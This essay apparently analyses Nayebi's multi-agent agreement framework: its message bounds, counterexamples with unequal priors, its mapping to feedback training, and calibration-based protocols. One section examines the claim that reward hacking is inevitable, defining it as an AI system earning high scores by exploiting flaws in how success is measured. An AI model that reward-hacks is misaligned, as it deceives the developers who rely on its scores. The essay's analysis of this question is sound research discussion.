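|---|---|---|---|
| A's own prior | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B's own prior | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| The prior that fits both | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A's first expected value | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B's first expected value | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Step 3 succeeds at once, because a single prior fits both agents' posteriors. Suppose the true state is 1. A reports a probability of 2/3. B already knows the state and reports a probability of 1. If the state were 2, B would have learned from A's report that it was not 3, and he would have reported 0. A therefore concludes that the state is 1, and they agree. In the other two states, they also agree after one message each.

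### How Nayebi counts the messages

According to Nayebi's main theorem, the agents reach agreement within

O( *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷ / (ε²δ²) )

messages. The first term covers the search for a common prior, and the second covers the conversation that follows it. Three lemmas lead to this bound.

In the refinement lemma for the search, Nayebi argues that until the agents agree, O(*N*) messages are enough to refine at least one agent's partition. The argument is that if two agents disagree, someone on the path between them must receive a "surprising" message, which rules out a state that the listener had thought possible. One pass along the tree, which takes O(*N*) messages, is enough for this.

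The common prior lemma bounds the whole search at O(*N*²*D*) messages. Nayebi presents the lemma as an extension of Hellman's result, and the bound follows from a simple count. Each agent's partition starts with at least one cell and can never have more than *D*, so it can split at most *D* − 1 times. All *N* agents together can therefore make at most *N*(*D* − 1) refinements. If each refinement takes O(*N*) messages, the total is O(*N*²*D*).

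The last lemma concerns agents who already share a prior. Aaronson had proved that any given pair among *N* agents agrees after O(*Ng*²/(ε²δ²)) messages, where *g* is the length of the longest path in the tree, which is at worst about *N*. Nayebi needs all the pairs to agree at once. There are fewer than *N*² pairs, so it is enough if each pair fails with a probability of at most δ/*N*². Putting this in place of δ, and *N* in place of *g*, gives

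*N* · *N*² / (ε² · (δ/*N*²)²) = *N*⁷ / (ε²δ²).

With *M* objectives, the agents repeat this process *M* times, which multiplies both terms by *M*. They must also limit the chance of failure on each objective to δ/*M*, so that the chance of failing on any of them stays below δ. Because the second term has δ² in its denominator, this multiplies it by another *M*², for a total factor of *M*³.

The limit grows quickly. Suppose ten agents discuss five objectives, with ε = δ = 1/20. The second term is 5³ × 10⁷ × 20² × 20², or 200 trillion, before multiplying by the constant that the O leaves out. The first term is 500 × *D*, which is larger only if there are more than 400 billion states. This is an upper limit for the worst case, and real conversations might be much shorter. Nayebi also shows that the limit stays the same if the agents send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of an exact figure.

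### Disagreement that surprises nobody

The inspectors with unequal priors contradict the refinement lemma. Their conversation stuck at 1/3 and 1/2, and no further message could refine either partition.

The lemma holds when the agents share a prior. Once every message is predictable, their estimates are common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that those estimates are equal. So if the agents still disagree, at least one of them can't yet predict every message. With different priors, the agents can disagree even when each can predict exactly what the other will say.

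Sharing something other than their expected values would not help the inspectors. Before the conversation began, sections 1, 2 and 3 were in the same cell of A's partition and the same cell of B's. An inspector can base a message only on what she knows, so each would send the same message in all three cases. No conversation can separate states that none of its participants can tell apart. If two agents give such states different relative weights, no prior that gives those states positive probability can fit both agents.

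Nayebi states the common prior lemma "with probability 1" over the agents' type profiles, which would allow for rare exceptions. But the inspectors are not a rare exception, because B could have weighted sections 1, 2 and 3 in almost any other way and there would still be no common prior that fits them.

The algorithm's behavior with these inspectors would depend on how strict step 3 is. If step 3 requires a prior that gives some probability to sections 1, 2 and 3, it will fail every time, and the inspectors will return to step 1 forever. If it allows any prior over the nine sections, the algorithm can choose one that puts equal weight on sections 4 to 9 and none on the rest. This prior conflicts with neither inspector's posteriors, because it gives no weight to the sections over which they differ. But in step 4 the inspectors would then have to condition on a prior that gives probability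 0 to everything they still consider possible.

Lipman's seller and buyer are a simpler counterexample. Their probabilities were 2/3 and 1/3, and neither had private information to share, so if ε is below 1/3, no conversation can satisfy the criterion. This contradicts the theorem as well as its proof, because Nayebi states the theorem for rational agents with any priors.

The exact message formats and several proofs are in the appendices of an extended version of the AAAI paper. But no message format could help two agents who have nothing to tell each other, so fixing the theorem would require another assumption. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi presented the same algorithm, in which agents exchange messages until their type profiles are compatible with a common prior and then condition on it.

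### Which assumptions would repair it?

The agents could tell each other everything they know instead of only their expected values, and sometimes this makes a difference. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and consider whether the results match. Suppose that, whatever they roll, Alice gives a match a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 1/6. They can exchange these probabilities forever without learning anything, but they could settle the question by telling each other their rolls.

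This works for Alice and Bob because the two rolls together determine the answer. The inspectors would gain nothing from it, because A would report that the fault is in {1, 2, 3}, B would report {1, 2, 3, 4}, and they would still be left with {1, 2, 3}.

Fuller messages therefore guarantee agreement only if we also assume that the agents' pooled information always identifies the true state. Each agent then announces its cell, everyone works out the state, and everyone's expected value is the value of the objective in that state. This takes *N* announcements and works for any priors that don't rule out the true state, so the agents don't need to search for a common prior.

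The alternative is to let the agents make new observations. The inspectors reached a common prior once private news about two of the sections made their partitions tight.

But tightness also means that the agents' pooled information identifies the state. Suppose two states were in the same cell for A and also in the same cell for B. If we split A's cell between those two states, B's cell would still join the parts. This cannot happen in a tight profile, where every split must cut the states into parts that nothing joins. So once their partitions were tight, the inspectors could have found the fault by pooling their information, whatever their priors.

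If two agents interpret evidence in the same way, enough of it can bring their probabilities within ε of each other, even though no common prior fits them both. But the time this takes depends on how quickly they can collect evidence, which has little to do with *N*²*D*. On a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, the decisive evidence may come too late to be useful.

### Conditioning on a prior that nobody held

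Even if step 3 finds a prior that fits, none of the agents ever held that prior. It is therefore not obvious what conditioning on it means, especially since the criterion for agreement uses each agent's own prior.

If the fitted prior gives some probability to everything the agents consider possible, the step is harmless, because an agent that replaced its own prior with the fitted one would always compute the same expected values.

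Nayebi (2025), in *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the framework as a generalisation of Aumann's theorem "without assuming common priors". This is true only in the sense that the agents need not start with a common prior. For the guarantee to hold, there must still be a common prior that fits their later beliefs.

Nayebi and Hellman use "prior" in different senses. Nayebi writes that in the typical setting each agent has a single prior, and measures the distance between these priors. Learning cannot change that distance. Hellman's prior distance can shrink only because it takes into account every prior that would fit an agent's present beliefs.

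Another problem is that the definition does not specify whose probability of failure the symbol Pr denotes. In Aaronson's framework, it was the probability under the shared prior. Here there are several candidates, and the choice can change whether the agents satisfy the criterion. For example, in the three-state table with ε = 0.3, the agents' expected values before they talk differ by more than ε only in state 1. The fitted prior assigns state 1 a probability of 1/3, A's own prior assigns it 1/2, and B's assigns it 1/5. If δ is 0.4, the agents already satisfy the criterion under the fitted prior and B's prior, but not under A's.

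Aaronson's theorem limits the probability of failure only under the fitted prior. An agent whose own prior puts most of its weight on the cells where the conversation fails would assign failure a much higher probability.

Agents could also reach agreement by changing their priors. The inspectors could adopt the prior halfway between their own, which gives sections 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 7/24, 7/24 and 10/24. Both would then say 5/12. This might be a sensible compromise, particularly if Hanson is right that neither has much reason to trust the individual part of their own prior. But conditioning does not require it, and it would not satisfy Nayebi's criterion, because the expected values under their original priors are still 1/3 and 1/2. Developers could make a similar change to an AI system by retraining it, but the protocol has no step that changes priors.

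### One objective for everyone

In Nayebi's formulation, each agent has its own prior, but all the agents have the same objective *f*. They agree on the value of *f* in each state, though they can disagree about its expected value when they are unsure which state is the true one. If they all knew the true state, they would agree.

The inspectors who settled on 1/3 and then argued about digging up the road would have valued an immediate repair differently even if both had known exactly where the fault was. We would need one function for A and another for B to describe them. The framework assumes that this kind of conflict doesn't occur.

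In the version with limited computation, Nayebi requires each agent to be able to evaluate the objective in any given state, but not to have an explicit formula for it. Nayebi compares this to checking whether a task was done correctly without specifying how to do it. The requirement is reasonable for a computer program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but harder to accept for harmlessness, because two people can read the same answer, know all the same facts about it, and still judge it differently.

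There are two possible ways around this. One is to use the *M* objectives, with one for A's values and another for B's. The inspectors could then agree on how well an immediate repair would serve each set of values. They would still have to decide how much weight to give each objective, and the framework does not help with that.

The other is to treat the right values as an unknown fact and include them in the description of a state. A and B would then have different priors about how bad a closed road really is. They would have to accept that such a fact exists, which many people would not. They would also need some observation that bears on it. Without one, they are like the seller and the buyer, with different priors and nothing to tell each other that would change their minds.

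### Comparison with training from human feedback

Nayebi maps the framework onto methods for training language models on human judgments. The best known is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare or rate a language model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization doesn't use a reward model, and Constitutional AI has an AI system judge answers against a list of written principles.

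| In the framework | In training |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal, privacy |
| Agents | Human raters, some of them experts, and AI systems |
| States | Prompts and records of what the model did, including its use of tools |
| Messages | Choices between two answers, ratings on a scale, safety flags |
| Agreement | Consistent scores from the reward model, and combined preferences that have settled |

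The comparison with ordinary feedback training is loose. Nayebi's agents all send and receive messages, and each works out what the others must have seen. In feedback training, a rater does not hear the model's expected value and revise her own. She also usually judges one particular answer, so her rating is closer to the objective's value in one state than to an average over many. When the model receives a rating, training adjusts its parameters slightly to make similar answers more or less likely, but the model does not rule out states.

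A reward model trained on all the raters' judgments gives each answer one score, even if the raters still disagree as much as before. This is closer to the inspectors' halfway prior than to a conversation in which the inspectors learn from each other.

Nayebi defends such idealisations on the grounds that the framework describes the best case. If perfectly rational agents with perfect communication find it hard to agree, people and real AI systems should find it at least as hard. That is a reason to take the difficulty seriously, but a protocol that succeeded for ideal agents could still fail for raters and language models.

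Nayebi's LessWrong post about this work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025), recommends that developers use exchanges with several turns instead of one-shot feedback and aim for a small set of objectives. For that set, Nayebi proposes *corrigibility*, an AI system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown, which the post divides into five objectives in strict order of priority.

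The discussion under the post was mostly about these recommendations. One commenter suspected that an agent with strictly ranked objectives would in practice attend only to the first, because it could nearly always do a little more to secure it. Nayebi answered that the safety objectives are tests of a single step and do not depend on predictions about the distant future. The first commenter accepted this for the mathematics, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI system that was short-sighted in the right way. A second commenter suggested that training on human text might transfer most of the necessary information before any feedback begins. Nayebi replied that the total amount to be transferred is the same at whatever stage it happens. The second commenter answered that some of the information is much easier to transfer than the rest.

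The first commenter also asked when *D* could be small in practice, and suggested looking for a few features that summarise what matters about a situation. Nayebi agreed that this fits the framework. Fewer states would lower the limit on the number of messages but would not remove a difference in priors. The seller and the buyer, for example, had only two states and still could not agree.

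## How much communication and computation does agreement take?

Even when agents with different priors can agree, they may need a very large number of messages to do so. For *N* agents, *M* objectives and *D* states, Nayebi's upper bound was O(*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages. The first term covers finding a common prior, and the second covers the discussion that follows. Suppose two agents with one objective and ε = δ = 0.1 face a task with 30 yes-or-no features, which has 2<sup>30</sup> states, or about a billion. Ignoring all constants, including the powers of *N*, the first term is about a billion messages and the second is about 10,000.

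| Stage | Limit on messages | Time at one message a second |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a common prior | about 1 billion | 34 years |
| Agreeing once they have one | 10,000 | under 3 hours |
| Aaronson's limit for agents who start with a common prior | 1,000 | 17 minutes |

Thirty features is a small task. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible twenty-word prompts.

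The billion comes from a pessimistic count, in which every round of messages splits only one cell. The agents could do much better by describing what they know instead of exchanging expected values. With 2<sup>30</sup> states, an agent has at most 2<sup>30</sup> cells, so it can name its own cell in 30 bits. After 60 bits, neither agent has any private information left, and if they still disagree, no further talk will help. So a large *D* doesn't by itself require a long conversation. Sharing everything takes many bits only when the agents have a great deal of information, as people and language models do.

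### The least that any protocol needs

A lower bound gives a number of bits below which no protocol can succeed. The most general one that Nayebi states is

Ω( *MN*² log(1/ε) )

bits, where Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". It applies to the hardest choice of objectives, states and priors, so easier cases may need less.

The proof in Nayebi (2025), the earlier version of the paper, uses a hard case in which each agent holds a private random number and the objective is the sum of the numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With two agents, let A's number be *x* and B's be *y*, both between 0 and 1, so the objective is (*x* + *y*)/2. Each agent knows its own number and has to estimate the other's. The gap between their expected values is half the difference between the two estimation errors. Because the numbers are independent, the errors rarely cancel, so both must be small for the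 agents to agree. Each agent therefore has to tell the other its number to within roughly ε.

A message of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases. A needs to distinguish about 1/ε cases, which takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits, or about seven bits for ε = 0.01. With *M* objectives, each about its own set of numbers, the agents need *M* times as many bits. Nayebi then adds up the bound over every pair of agents, which gives the factor *N*².

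All the agents in this case have the same uniform prior, so differing priors do not explain the number of bits they need. If priors can differ, the bound can hold trivially. Lipman's seller and buyer, for example, have nothing to tell each other and cannot agree after any number of bits, so the lower bound of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits holds for them.

### Can the pairs be added up?

The bound for one pair can't be summed over all pairs, because different pairs can use the same bits. For example, one agent can act as a hub. Every other agent sends it a rounded version of its number, and the hub adds them up and sends the scaled sum back to each. Every pair then agrees, even though each agent has sent its number only once.

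For a hundred agents and ε = 0.001, eleven bits per message are enough to keep the rounding errors within the limit. The hub and the 99 others exchange 198 messages, or about 2,200 bits. Counting log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) bits for each of the 4,950 pairs would give about 49,000 bits. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the hub's total but quadruples the pairwise total, so no constant factor can make *N*² the right growth rate for the hub's total.

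The sum therefore justifies a communication requirement proportional to *N*, not *N*², and only when ε is well below 1/*N*. If the hundred agents needed to agree only to within 0.01, they could stay silent, because each number changes the scaled sum by at most 0.01. Some other objective might justify the factor *N*².

### What differing priors add

Nayebi gives two further lower bounds that do depend on the priors. Both use a prior distance, ν. For two agents with one prior each, ν is the absolute difference between their prior probabilities for each state, summed over all states. For the inspectors with unequal priors over nine sections, ν is 8/45, or about 0.18.

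A *smooth* protocol, which must bring the agents' posteriors to less than ν/2 apart by the time they agree, needs Ω(*MN*²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits. Nayebi calls this a strict improvement on the general bound, but the improvement is small. The proposition requires ν to be at most 1, so the differing priors add at most 1 to log(1/ε) for each pair and each objective. For the inspectors at ε = 0.01, ν is 0.18 and log(1/ε) is 6.6.

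The other bound is much larger and applies to protocols whose messages shift beliefs gradually. Nayebi calls these *bounded-Bayes-factor* protocols. In them, a message of *b* bits may be at most β<sup>*b*</sup> times as likely in one state as in another, for some fixed β. Suppose β = 2 and an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.1. To reach 0.9, the agent needs at least seven bits, because the odds of the hypothesis have to grow by a factor of 81 and each bit can at most double them.

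Under this rule no message can rule out a state, because a message that is impossible in one state but possible in another is infinitely more likely in the second. Inspector A broke the rule when she said 1/3, which excluded sections 7, 8 and 9. To follow it, she would have to answer partly at random, like a rater who sometimes presses the wrong button. Nayebi shows that the protocol with "high", "medium" and "low" messages can be changed to satisfy the rule with β = 3 with little added overhead.

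The bound is

Ω( *MN*² [ *D*ν + log(1/ε) ] )

bits, and it has three more conditions:

- Aumann's procedure for finding what is common knowledge reaches every state.
- The agents' partitions are tight.
- The agents follow the route of Nayebi's algorithm, so they first establish a common prior from the ratios in their posteriors.

It makes sense that *D* appears here. With a tight profile, two agents' posteriors contain *D* − 1 independent ratios between states, and the common prior depends on all of them. If the agents have to settle these ratios one by one, in small steps, their conversation will be long.

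But by Hellman and Samet's result, agents with tight partitions have such a prior before they communicate. If they know each other's priors, as the protocol assumes, they can calculate it without communicating, and Aaronson's limit, which doesn't depend on *D*, applies from the start.

Suppose A and B want to agree on whether the fault in a pipe with a billion sections is under the road. A's gauge narrows the fault down to a pair of neighbouring sections, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on. B's gauge is offset by one, so it shows {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on, ending with the last section alone. These partitions satisfy both conditions. A tells B whether her pair is odd or even, counting pairs along the pipe. The two sections in B's cell belong to neighbouring pairs of A's, one odd and one even, so he now knows exactly where the fault is. He tells A whether it is under the road. They agree after two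 bits, even with a billion states and whatever their priors, provided neither had ruled out the true section.

These two messages rule out states, so they break the rule about gradual shifts. But the inspectors could follow the rule by repeating each answer many times with some random errors. The number of repetitions depends on the error rate, the confidence they want and how strongly each inspector favoured one section in a cell over the other, but not on the length of the pipe. The factor *D* therefore comes from building the common prior in the prescribed way, and agents who only want to agree can avoid it.

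Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds for this class of protocols as closely matched. The lower bound contains *D*ν and the upper bound contains *D* alone, so their dependence on *D* matches only if ν stays about the same as *D* grows.

### Agents who have to estimate

The agents so far could compute any expected value instantly. A *bounded agent* has limited computation and must estimate expectations by sampling. In 2003 Hanson introduced "Bayesian wannabes", agents who estimate expectations as if they had enough computing power. According to Nayebi's summary, Hanson showed that their disagreements come from their computational limits rather than from differing information.

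Aaronson gave agents with limited computation a protocol for imitating perfect Bayesians with unlimited computation. A referee who sees their conversation should hardly be able to tell the difference, and Nayebi compares this requirement to a Turing test for rationality. Nayebi extends the idea to many agents and objectives and to differing priors, and calls the agents *total Bayesian wannabes*. For any yes-or-no test of the conversation, the probability of a "yes" may differ by at most a set number ρ between the real Bayesians and the imitators.

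The method is a *sampling tree*. Suppose B has announced a figure, and A now wants to estimate the probability that the fault is under the road.

1. A draws sections at random and keeps those that fit her gauge and B's announcement.
2. To check whether a section fits the announcement, she has to work out what B would have said if the fault were there. She therefore imagines B drawing sections that fit his own gauge.
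3. B's imagined sections also have to fit whatever A had said earlier, so she must imagine B imagining her draws, and so on back to the beginning of the conversation.

Each earlier message adds a level to the tree. If each sample requires *K* samples on the level below, *T* messages require about *K*<sup>*T*</sup> samples. With *K* = 100, ten messages require about 10<sup>20</sup> samples.

The agents' estimates are slightly off, so they also add a little random noise to what they announce. Without it, a small error in a listener's estimate could make an honest figure look impossible. Nayebi uses *triangular* noise, whose probability falls steadily to zero as the noise gets larger. Noise that is equally likely anywhere within a range doesn't work, because its probability drops abruptly at the edge, where a small error could still make a possible message look impossible.

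In Nayebi's theorem, *K* must be at least 1/α, where α is a noise setting between ε/50 and ε/40. If the agents lack a common prior, the cost includes a term of about

*K* <sup>*N*²*D* · ln(3*MN*²*D*/δ′) / ln(1/α)</sup>,

where δ′ is the allowed chance of failing to find one. (This takes the exponent as positive, as the argument requires, although the printed formula makes it negative.) Multiplying this by the time that each sample and evaluation takes gives the running time, and Nayebi counts people and AI systems separately because people are usually slower.

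For two inspectors of the nine-section pipe, with ε = 1/2, α = 1/100, *K* = 100 and δ′ = 1/4, the formula gives about 10<sup>95</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Even if the inspectors could learn each other's priors only by sampling, 100,000 draws would typically give each of the nine probabilities to within about a tenth of a percentage point. They could then list the probabilities in a table and do the rest by hand. The tree takes far more computation than a plain table when *D* is small, and its exponential growth in *D* makes it infeasible when *D* is large.

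The example in the paper leaves this term out by giving two agents a common prior. They have one objective, and they need only come within 1/2 of each other half the time, with ρ also set to 1/2. The formula then gives about

10<sup>10<sup>13.28</sup></sup>

calls to the sampling and evaluation routines. To write this number out would take some 19 trillion digits. Aaronson's limit for agents with unlimited computation and the same ε and δ is eight messages.

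Nayebi concludes that limited computation can slow agreement exponentially. But the huge number is an upper bound on how long one method takes, so a faster method may exist. Part of its size also comes from loose estimates in the derivation. For example, the exponent contains *N*<sup>21</sup>, which is about two million for two agents. That term comes from a bound designed for many agents communicating through the least convenient network.

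### Differences too rare to find

Nayebi gives a lower bound for bounded agents, but it covers only sampling-tree protocols. Two agents have almost the same prior, but differ by ν over a rare state. If the state has probability about ν, an agent who draws *n* samples misses it with probability about *e*<sup>−*n*ν</sup>, so it needs around 1/ν samples to have a fair chance of seeing it. Nayebi sets ν to about *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>, which makes the number of samples exponential in *D*.

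With *D* = 30, ν is about 10<sup>−13</sup> and the agents need about ten trillion samples. The framework lets them evaluate the objective in any state they choose, so they could have evaluated it in all thirty states with thirty calls. The hard part of sampling is therefore learning how likely the state is, and the agents may not need to know that.

Tiny differences between priors usually don't prevent agreement within ε. An objective lies between 0 and 1, so moving a probability of 10<sup>−13</sup> from one state to another changes its expected value by at most 10<sup>−13</sup>. The change could be larger after the agents learn something, because a rare state may be the most likely one left in its cell, but such a cell is itself rare. If two agents have the same information and their priors differ by ν, the gap between their expected values, averaged over what they might learn, is at most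 ν, so the probability that they differ by more than ε is at most ν/ε. For *D* = 30 and ε = 0.1, this is about one in a trillion. Unless δ is even smaller, the agents satisfy the criterion without finding the needle.

The needle would matter if the rare state were a catastrophe so bad that a 10<sup>−13</sup> chance of it was worth worrying about. The agents would then need an ε of about that size, or a different objective. Nayebi notes that the framework can represent rare events and proposes agreement on specific measures of risk as future work. Agents who asked only about the worst outcomes would be asking about the needle directly. But the proposition requires many samples even if the difference they reveal doesn't affect agreement.

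### Should developers align AI systems to only a few objectives?

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi concluded from these results that aligning AI systems to all human values is intractable, so developers should choose small sets of objectives. The paper calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle.

The proof shows that the amount of communication grows in proportion to *M* when every objective depends on separate private information. This growth alone need not make agreement impractical. Suppose a person and an AI system have to agree on a million such objectives to within 0.01. If each sends about seven bits per objective, they exchange 14 million bits, which is less than two megabytes. The person's share takes longer to produce. If she gives one bit every ten seconds by choosing between two answers, her seven million choices take about ten years of full-time work, which a company could divide among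 a few hundred raters and finish in a couple of weeks.

Agreement becomes impractical only if *M* is exponentially large, as in Nayebi's example of one objective for every state. But if all those objectives concern the same states, the agents don't need a separate conversation about each. In the task with 30 features, two agents can tell each other their cells in 60 bits, and then they have nothing left to share about any objective, whether there are five or a billion. Real objectives overlap in this way. A doctor has to explain only once whether a dose of a drug is dangerous, even though that fact bears on an answer's helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

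Human values might still be so varied that learning them takes a vast amount of information, but the theorem assumes this about people when it gives each objective its own independent numbers. One good reason to begin with a few objectives on which most people agree is that it is easier to check whether an AI system meets them. The lower bound strengthens the case for doing so only to the extent that the objectives have little in common.

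### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi also concludes in the paper that *reward hacking* is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. In the talk, Nayebi adds that every reward function can be hacked somewhere.

What Nayebi proves is that a sampling-tree protocol can need an enormous number of samples to detect a rare difference between two priors. To get from there to reward hacking takes at least three more steps:

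1. The score must be wrong in some of the states that nobody sampled. In the framework, all the agents share one objective, so there is no separate, flawed score to exploit. A reward model could also score unfamiliar answers correctly by generalising from similar ones.
2. The AI system must be able to reach those states. If they remain as rare as the prior makes them, almost nothing goes wrong.
3. Training must push the system towards them. This is plausible, because training searches for high scores and may find in practice what random sampling would almost never turn up. But nobody in the framework chooses the state, so it contains no such search.

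Nayebi also argues that the lower bound for gradual messages extends the conclusion to agents with unlimited computation. But the needle makes ν about *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>, so *D*ν is close to zero and the differing priors add almost nothing to that bound. With thirty states, they add about three trillionths.

Nayebi recommends that developers concentrate on the "safety-critical slices" of the state space and search them adversarially instead of trying to cover everything evenly. This advice holds up better than the theorem behind it. If a developer tests 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A system that answers a million prompts a day could then fail 300 times a day. Targeted testing can find rare failures with far fewer samples. A failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary prompts might occur once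 in a thousand prompts about dangerous chemicals, so testers who looked there would need around a thousand samples to find it. But they would first have to suspect that the danger lay in that slice, and random sampling is unlikely to reveal this, however many samples they take.

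## Can a record of accurate predictions replace a common prior?

The two inspectors with unequal priors ended their conversation at 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing either could say would have moved the other. Suppose they inspect thousands more pipes, and after each inspection a crew digs up the pipe and tells them where the fault was. They can then look back at all the pipes for which A finished at 1/3 and B at 1/2, and count how often the fault was under the road. If it was there a third of the time, B's figure was too high, and he can discover this without knowing where his prior came from.

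*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) builds a protocol on this idea. Its example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than she will ever see, but she notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the model predicts the outcome of a new case, the doctor replies with her own prediction, and they take turns until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome. Nayebi, whose protocol has to find a prior that fits both parties, lists this one among the frameworks that need no common prior.

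### Calibration given what the other party said

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives probability *p* occur in a share *p* of cases. Calibration alone does not produce agreement. Suppose the fault is under the road for half of all pipes. Inspector A gives this a probability of 0.5 for every pipe. Inspector B gives it 0.8 for half of the pipes and 0.2 for the rest, and the fault is under the road for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Both inspectors are calibrated, but they disagree about every pipe.

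Collina and colleagues therefore require *conversation calibration*, which means that a party's predictions must be right on average even when the cases are sorted by what the other party has just said. In any round, among the days on which B said *v*′ in the previous round and A then replied *v*, the event must have occurred on a share *v* of days. If A hears B's 0.8 and repeats her 0.5, she fails, because the fault is under the road in 80% of those pipes. She can pass by moving to 0.8. If she knows something B doesn't, she can also split the group, saying 0.9 for some of the pipes and 0.7 for others.

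In Aumann's proof, the common prior ensured that both agents were calculating the same number. A record of predictions and outcomes does the same, because the number is now the share of days on which the event occurred, which either party can count. If each party sticks to one estimate of that share and their estimates differ, at most one of them can be calibrated.

Collina and colleagues describe their condition as weaker than Bayesian rationality, and they prove that a Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies it. A Bayesian may fail to satisfy it if their prior is wrong. For example, the person who was certain that a coin had exactly a 60% chance of heads obeyed every law of probability, but would be badly calibrated if the coin were fair. The parties don't need to share a prior to use the protocol, but they must be willing to follow the record where it contradicts their own priors.

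### Why disagreement runs out

The proof uses the *squared error* of a prediction, which is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). When A says 0.5, her squared error is always 0.25. When B says 0.8, his is 0.04 in the 80% of cases where the event happens and 0.64 in the other 20%, which averages 0.16. His average is also 0.16 when he says 0.2. If A adopts B's predictions, she cuts her average squared error by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between their predictions.

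This relation between the gap and the improvement is general. Consider the days on which A said *a* and B replied *b*.

1. Because B is conversation calibrated, the event occurred on a share *b* of these days.
2. The average squared error of any fixed figure *c* on these days is therefore (*c* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).
3. This is (*a* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*) for A's figure and *b*(1 − *b*) for B's. B's reply is better by (*a* − *b*)².

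In any round where the parties are more than ε apart on more than a share δ of all days, the average squared error falls by more than δε². The average never rises, and the error doesn't change on days when the parties have already agreed. Since the average starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, there are fewer than 1/(δε²) rounds with that much disagreement. After that, the parties agree to within ε on all but a share δ of days.

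Aaronson's bound has the same form, but his δ was a probability under the agents' shared prior, while δ in this theorem is a share of actual days. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, but about 250 are enough because a calibrated party's average squared error is at most 1/4.

### How a machine can keep its side

Even a forecaster who understands nothing about the subject can be calibrated. The algorithm that Collina and colleagues use keeps a tally for each probability it might announce, showing whether that probability has been too low or too high so far. It finds two neighbouring probabilities, the lower of which has been too low and the upper too high, and announces either. It then records the error under the upper one if the event happens and under the lower one if it doesn't. In both cases the new error is in the opposite direction to that probability's past errors, so no tally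 can drift far, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Over 10,000 days, the algorithm's forecasts differ from a perfectly calibrated set by at most about 0.02 a day on average.

Collina and colleagues turn any existing model into a conversation partner by dividing the numbers the human might give into narrow bands and running a separate copy of this algorithm for each round and each band. The model's own prediction is its first message.

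The guarantee can require a very large number of cases. With ε = δ = 0.1, the constants in the proof require about 14 trillion days before it applies in full. That number covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes, and ordinary sequences should need far fewer days. But suppose each party's figures fall into ten bands, which gives 100 combinations. Estimating the frequency in each combination to within about 0.05 takes about 100 cases, so even if cases are spread evenly, the parties need some 10,000, which would take a doctor who sees twenty patients a day two years.

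A less obvious weakness of the algorithm is that the model's own information affects only its first prediction. From the third round on, the model looks up which band the doctor's last figure was in and forecasts from how earlier cases in that band turned out. If she is calibrated, the forecast will be close to her last figure, so once the record is long enough they will agree in the third round. The theorem still guarantees that their final figure is at least as accurate as the model's first one. But the model has deferred to her, and any information it had that its first figure didn't convey is lost.

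### Reporting only an action

Doctors do not usually state probabilities, so in a second version of the protocol each party names only the action it thinks best. Both judge actions by the doctor's *utility function*, which gives each combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the value is 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, 0.6 for treating a healthy patient, and 0 for leaving a sick one alone. On 100 days, the model recommends treatment and the doctor replies that she would leave the patient alone. On those days she puts the probability that the patient is sick at 10% on average, so she expects an average value of 0.9 from her own choice and 0.64 from the model's.

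Calibration now means that a party's predictions must match the outcomes on average across the days with the same pair of actions, its own and the other party's last one. If the doctor meets this condition, 10 of the 100 patients were in fact sick, and her choice was better by 0.26 a day. Each round in which the parties disagree by more than ε on more than a share δ of days therefore raises the average utility by more than εδ. Because utility can't exceed 1, such disagreement lasts at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, or about 100 for ε = δ = 0.1. This limit does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

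The proof needs a small repair. Collina and colleagues let a conversation continue if either party thinks the other's action is worse by more than ε, but they count a gain of ε for each day it continues. If the doctor thinks both actions are equally good and only the model objects to hers, her reply may gain nothing. The parties should instead stop as soon as the current speaker thinks the other's last suggestion is within ε of the best action. The other party suggested that action because they thought it was best, so both can accept it.

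Actions also carry less information than probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob must judge whether a claim is true. In one case, Alice's evidence supports a probability of 0.70. If they exchange probabilities, Bob combines her 0.70 with his own evidence and arrives at 0.55. Alice has another piece of evidence whose meaning depends on Bob's, and it brings her to 0.45, so they end up rejecting the claim. If they exchange only verdicts, Alice says yes and Bob, at 0.55, also says yes. He would have said yes even if his evidence had supported hers, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and they settle on yes. In this example, the verdict they agree on is different a quarter of the time from the one their combined evidence supports.

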